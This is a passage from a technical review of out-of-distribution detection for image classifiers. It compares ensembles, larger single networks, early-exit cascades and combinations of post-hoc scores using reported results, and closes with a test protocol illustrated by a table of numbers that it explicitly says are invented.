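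Abe and colleagues also compared accuracy, plotting error on shifted data against error on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The single networks lay close to a line, and ensembles of four lay on almost the same line. An ensemble was therefore about as accurate on shifted data as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data. The pattern also held for log loss and the Brier score, and mixing architectures within an ensemble didn't change it.

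All of these shifted datasets use the same classes as the training data. CINIC-10, for example, contains ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and other datasets add blur or fog to ordinary test images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting would therefore count every image as ID, and flagging one would be a false positive. The experiments don't directly test whether a detector can identify new classes.

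Xia and Bouganis found a similar result about disagreement for new classes in their ImageNet-200 test, but ensembling still lowered FPR95. Averaging can reduce errors in the members' scores even if disagreement is a poor signal. A direct test is needed to show whether a larger network reduces these errors equally well.

Abe and colleagues describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

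### Three small networks or one of equal size

Xu and colleagues ran such a test with new classes, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. They accept Abe and colleagues' conclusion for ordinary ensembles but attribute it to a lack of diversity. An ensemble of three ResNet-18s trained with cross-entropy performed worse than one ResNet-62 of the same total size, but three ResNet-18s trained with different objectives did far better than either. The table also includes other networks from the same work. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over five OOD datasets.

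| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-18s, cross-entropy | 27.78% | 94.56% |
| One ResNet-62, training loss not stated | 23.79% | 95.34% |
| One ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 27.18% | 94.90% |
| One ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 10.04% | 98.11% |
| Three ResNet-18s, one per objective | 5.58% | 98.73% |
| One network distilled from the mixed ensemble | 8.17% | 98.13% |

Xu and colleagues don't state which loss they used for the ResNet-62, but it was probably cross-entropy, because the network's FPR95 is close to that of the cross-entropy ResNet-50 and more than twice that of the supervised contrastive one. If so, the 18-point gap between the ResNet-62 and the mixed ensemble reflects both the use of several networks and the use of better training objectives.

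A large supervised contrastive network would be a fairer comparison, because supervised contrastive training accounts for much of the mixed ensemble's advantage. The ResNet-50 is the closest available example, although it has four fewer blocks than the ResNet-62. The mixed ensemble's advantage shrinks to about 4.5 points when compared with the ResNet-50. Half of that comes from one dataset, iSUN, where FPR95 was 7.88% for the ensemble and 19.36% for the ResNet-50. The ensemble also did better on the other four datasets, so mixing objectives probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain without repeated training runs.

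Even this comparison leaves out a single large network trained on all three objectives at once, with a separate output for each. If that network matched the ensemble, the gain would come from the variety of objectives and would not require separate networks.

The distilled network further weakens the case for keeping three networks. It has a third of the ensemble's weights but retains most of the ensemble's advantage over the cross-entropy networks. Its FPR95 is also lower than that of the supervised contrastive ResNet-50.

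The ensemble has lower latency than the ResNet-62. Xu and colleagues ran three ResNet-18s in parallel on one A100 GPU and measured 9.4 ms per batch of 16 images, compared with 9.3 ms for one ResNet-18 and 17.0 ms for the ResNet-62. A deep network has to compute its layers in order, whereas separate networks can run side by side if the GPU has spare capacity.

### Equal computation, and cascades that skip the second network

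Xia and Bouganis, in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023), compared enlarging a single network with adding a second network of the same size on ImageNet-1K. Both options use more computation. They used five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, two families of efficient image classifiers, and trained two networks of each size. The OOD images came from OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. The OOD score was energy, averaged over the two networks in each ensemble.

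Enlarging the network usually lowered the false-positive rate, but the effect varied with the network family, the dataset and the threshold, and a larger EfficientNet was sometimes worse on iNaturalist. Adding a second member consistently lowered the rate relative to the ensemble's own members, but this doesn't mean that two networks always have a lower rate than one larger network with the same computation.

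A cascade reduces the cost by running the second network only when it might change the decision. If the first network gives an input a score far from the threshold, averaging in a second score is unlikely to move it across. For FPR95, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use held-out ID inputs to find the threshold at which the first network accepts 95% of them.
2. Choose a window around this threshold. Xia and Bouganis extend it by ten percentiles of the scores on either side.
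3. Run the first network on each new input. If the score lies outside the window, keep it.
4. If the score lies inside the window, run the second network and average the two scores.
5. Set a new threshold on the cascade's final scores for held-out ID inputs, and use it for every decision.

A cascade can slow down when many inputs are OOD. The threshold for FPR95 lies in the lower tail of the ID scores, where OOD scores are common. In the earlier example of the "wide" Gaussian detector, a window that covers the lowest 15% of ID scores and everything below them also contains 83% of OOD scores. The cascade therefore runs an average of 1.49 networks per input when half the inputs are OOD, and 1.16 when one in 100 is.

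Xia and Bouganis correct for this by choosing the percentiles from the mixture of inputs the detector receives, which requires no labels. In the Gaussian example with equal numbers, the adjusted window contains 20% of all inputs, so the average falls to 1.2 networks per input. In their experiments, cascades with adjusted windows matched or beat single networks that used the same amount of computation in every OOD test.

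They also timed a cascade of two ResNet-50s on the related task of rejecting ID images that the classifier would mislabel. The second column gives the share of images each system could accept while keeping the error rate on them to 5%.

| System | Images accepted | Multiply-adds per image | Images per second, GPU | Latency, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 826 | 39.7 ms |
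| Two networks | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 439 | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 687 | 50.6 ms |
| Packed-Ensembles | 53.7% | 9.29 billion | 335 | 67.6 ms |

The cascade kept 85% of the second network's benefit and used 20% more computation than a single network. These figures don't measure OOD detection, where the share of inputs in the window may differ.

FPR95 at the intended threshold is the relevant result for a cascade with a fixed window. AUROC isn't a suitable measure because scores far from the threshold come from one network, so much of the ROC curve resembles that of a single model.

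### Combining several scores on one network

An ensemble can also combine different scores from the same network. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does this with four parts:

- The energy, after a method called SCALE has rescaled the network's features.
- ViM, a score that combines energy with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. A method called VRA first suppresses low activations and limits high ones.
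- A confidence score based on the distance from the features to the nearest class average.
- A bonus factor of 2 if the class with the largest logit is also the class with the nearest average.

The bonus uses a form of disagreement that needs only one network. On a Vision Transformer (ViT), the two ways of choosing a class agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but on only 43% to 66% of images in the four OOD datasets.

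The table compares the combined score with the best individual method Rakotoarivony tested on each network. BiT is a large convolutional network. Results are FPR95 followed by AUROC, both averaged over four OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR.

| Network and ID data | Best individual method | Its result | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet-1K | ASH-S | 33.19%, 92.94% | 27.57%, 94.10% |
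| ViT, ImageNet-1K | VRA with energy | 27.14%, 94.16% | 26.14%, 94.28% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ViM | 16.48%, 96.58% | 15.60%, 96.92% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ViM | 38.36%, 90.95% | 28.96%, 92.48% |

The gains range from about one point of FPR95 to more than nine. The combination also worked on every network, which is perhaps the more useful result. ASH-S, which prunes and rescales features, was the best individual method on BiT but had an FPR95 of 93.76% on ViT. All ten BiT results for VRA are identical to those for an older method, ReAct. One set is probably a copying error, so the true margin on BiT may be smaller.

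On ViT, the combined score had the lowest FPR95 only on Textures. VRA did better on iNaturalist, Places and SUN. Adding another score didn't help, and adding GEN raised average FPR95 from 26.14% to 29.77%.

Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that multiplying scores separates ID from OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. The proof assumes that the scores vary together more on ID inputs than on OOD inputs, and it measures separation by the gap between the average ID and OOD scores. Multiplying a score by ten makes that gap ten times as large without changing how the detector ranks inputs, so the proof guarantees nothing about FPR95 or AUROC.

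Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched for combinations among 28 scores. One of their methods fits a copula, a function that describes how several scores vary together, to held-out ID inputs. They chose the scores by beam search, which builds up the most promising sets one score at a time, and by sensitivity analysis, which tests 1,000 random sets and looks for the scores that the best ones share. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD.

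| Test | Best single score | Copula, beam search | Copula, sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 93.3% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.4% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 86.6% | 90.7% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.8% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |

Far-OOD detection improved in every test, but near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 didn't improve. Using more than four scores brought little or no further gain.

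Novello and colleagues kept the images used to choose the scores separate from the test images, but both came from the same OOD datasets, so the search could favour scores that suit those datasets. When they instead chose the scores using unrelated outliers, many of the resulting combinations still balanced near-OOD and far-OOD performance better than any single score.

Combining scores takes much less compute than adding networks, because most scores can share one forward pass, although ODIN has to run the network again. Neither of these works compares its combined scores with an ensemble of networks that uses the same amount of compute. A fair test would also let the ensemble combine several scores.

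### Recent single-model rivals and larger models

Two image studies from 2026 compare one network with five and reach opposite results. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduces MoDEX, which combines class-specific experts within one network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MoDEX had a detection score of 91.58 on images of house numbers, compared with 84.77 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100 images, MoDEX scored 89.28 and the ensemble scored 89.15. Their ID accuracies were also close, at 92.46% for MoDEX and 92.55% for the ensemble.

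*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tests methods that predict a range of plausible probabilities instead of one value. On house numbers, its single-network method scored 0.885, while the best ensembles scored 0.943 with five members and 0.953 with ten. One five-member Bayesian method scored 0.843, below the single network. The result evidently depends on which single model and which ensemble a study compares. Neither study gives the single network as much computation as the ensemble.

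The equal-budget evidence for large pretrained models comes from language modelling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares K models of N weights each with one model of NK weights. As the total number of weights grows, the loss approaches a lower limit with added members than with one larger model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles and single models with equal total weights or training compute, and its fitted scaling laws imply that the ensemble has the lower loss beyond some size. Both papers measure how well the models predict text, and a model with a lower loss doesn't necessarily have a lower FPR95.

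Disagreement scores may have a separate problem in large models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) measures how much the averaged predictions of several ensembles disagree. As each ensemble gains members, its average approaches the average over all possible training runs. The ensembles then give nearly the same prediction, and the mutual information (MI) between them approaches zero.

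The disagreement between individual networks remains, but averaging hides it. For an ensemble divided into groups of equal size,

total MI = MI between groups + average MI within groups.

Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and used images of house numbers as OOD data. As the groups grew, the MI between them shrank and its AUROC slowly fell. Part of the fall in MI may come from having fewer groups, since the upper limit on MI is 0.69 nats (log 2) with two groups and 2.30 nats (log 10, set by the ten classes) with 24. In a simpler regression example, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten, and their disagreement still shrank as the groups grew. Grouping doesn't affect ensemble entropy, because the average over all 24 networks stays the same.

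Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. Separately trained wide networks would then agree more, just as large ensembles do. In tests on handwritten digits, mutual information (MI) fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks became wider, but accuracy stayed stable and AUROC improved slightly. Lower MI doesn't harm detection if the ranking of the inputs stays the same.

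Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their disagreement came close to that of a trained ensemble, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The entropy of the smaller networks' averaged prediction was a worse detection score than the entropy of the wide network's prediction.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds that the spread between models accounts for a growing share of the reducible loss. This may be consistent with Kirsch, because the spread can shrink in absolute terms while the rest of the reducible loss shrinks faster. Either way, a disagreement score that worked on small networks needs to be retested on large ones.

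### A test protocol

The following protocol compares ensembles of three with all five rivals:

1. Decide whether the larger network must match the ensemble in weights, computation or latency. Train fifteen small networks, which make five ensembles with no members in common, and five larger networks. Use the same training data for all of them, and give the larger network the best training objective available to any member.
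2. Divide the held-out ID inputs into three parts, for tuning, for setting thresholds and for the final test. Take the tuning outliers from different datasets than the test outliers.
3. Give every detector the same list of scores and the same number of tuning attempts. Include combinations of scores, and tune the larger network's training settings as carefully as the small network's.
4. Set a separate threshold for each detector at 95% acceptance of ID inputs.
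5. Run all the detectors once on the same test inputs. Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.
6. Subtract the average result of each ensemble's members from the ensemble's own result, then average these differences. The larger networks have no natural pairing with the ensembles, so compare the averages of the two groups of runs.
7. Estimate the error from the choice of test images by redrawing the images with replacement many times. Use the same draw for both detectors, and recompute the difference each time.

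The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the results might look. Each OOD result gives FPR95 and then AUROC, averaged over five runs, with ID as the positive class. Computation is relative to one small network, and the ensemble's members run in parallel.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | ID accuracy | Computation | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member, maximum softmax probability | 66.0%, 76.5% | 48.0%, 87.0% | 76.0% | 1 | 10 ms |
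| Average member, energy | 62.0%, 78.0% | 40.0%, 90.0% | 76.0% | 1 | 10 ms |
| Best member on validation data, energy | 61.4%, 78.2% | 38.6%, 90.4% | 76.1% | 1 | 10 ms |
| Average member, combined scores | 61.5%, 78.4% | 33.0%, 92.0% | 76.0% | 1.1 | 12 ms |
| Larger network, energy | 59.5%, 79.6% | 38.2%, 90.6% | 78.4% | 3 | 18 ms |
| Ensemble, maximum softmax probability | 63.0%, 78.2% | 44.0%, 88.8% | 77.9% | 3 | 11 ms |
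| Ensemble, energy | 58.7%, 79.8% | 36.0%, 91.4% | 77.9% | 3 | 11 ms |
| Ensemble, combined scores | 58.2%, 80.1% | 30.5%, 92.8% | 77.9% | 3.3 | 13 ms |

Two averages can look far apart when the runs vary widely, so this table gives the differences in FPR95 between the ensemble and the single model, with 95% confidence intervals over training runs. The ensemble uses the energy score, and a negative number means it has the lower FPR95.

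| Ensemble compared with | Near-OOD FPR95, points | Far-OOD FPR95, points |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, energy | −3.3 ± 0.7 | −4.0 ± 1.2 |
| Best member, energy | −2.7 ± 1.0 | −2.6 ± 1.9 |
| Larger network, energy | −0.8 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.6 |
| Average member, combined scores | −2.8 ± 0.9 | +3.0 ± 1.4 |

To calculate the first interval, suppose the five ensembles improve on their own members by 3.1, 4.0, 2.6, 3.7 and 3.1 points. The average is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the standard error is 0.55/√5, or 0.25. With five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, or ±0.7 points.

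In this example, the ensemble clearly outperforms its members when all of them use energy as the score. It is unclear whether it outperforms the larger network, which classifies ID inputs slightly more accurately but takes longer to run. Maximum softmax probability would have been a poor score for reducing FPR95 here. A single network using energy has a lower FPR95 on both tests than the ensemble using maximum softmax probability, though the single network's near-OOD AUROC is 0.2 points lower.

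The best choice also depends on the expected inputs. For far-OOD inputs, a single network with combined scores outperforms the ensemble with the energy score and needs about a third of the computation. Compared with that single network, an ensemble with combined scores lowers FPR95 by 2.5 points on far-OOD inputs and 3.3 points on near-OOD inputs, but needs three times the computation.
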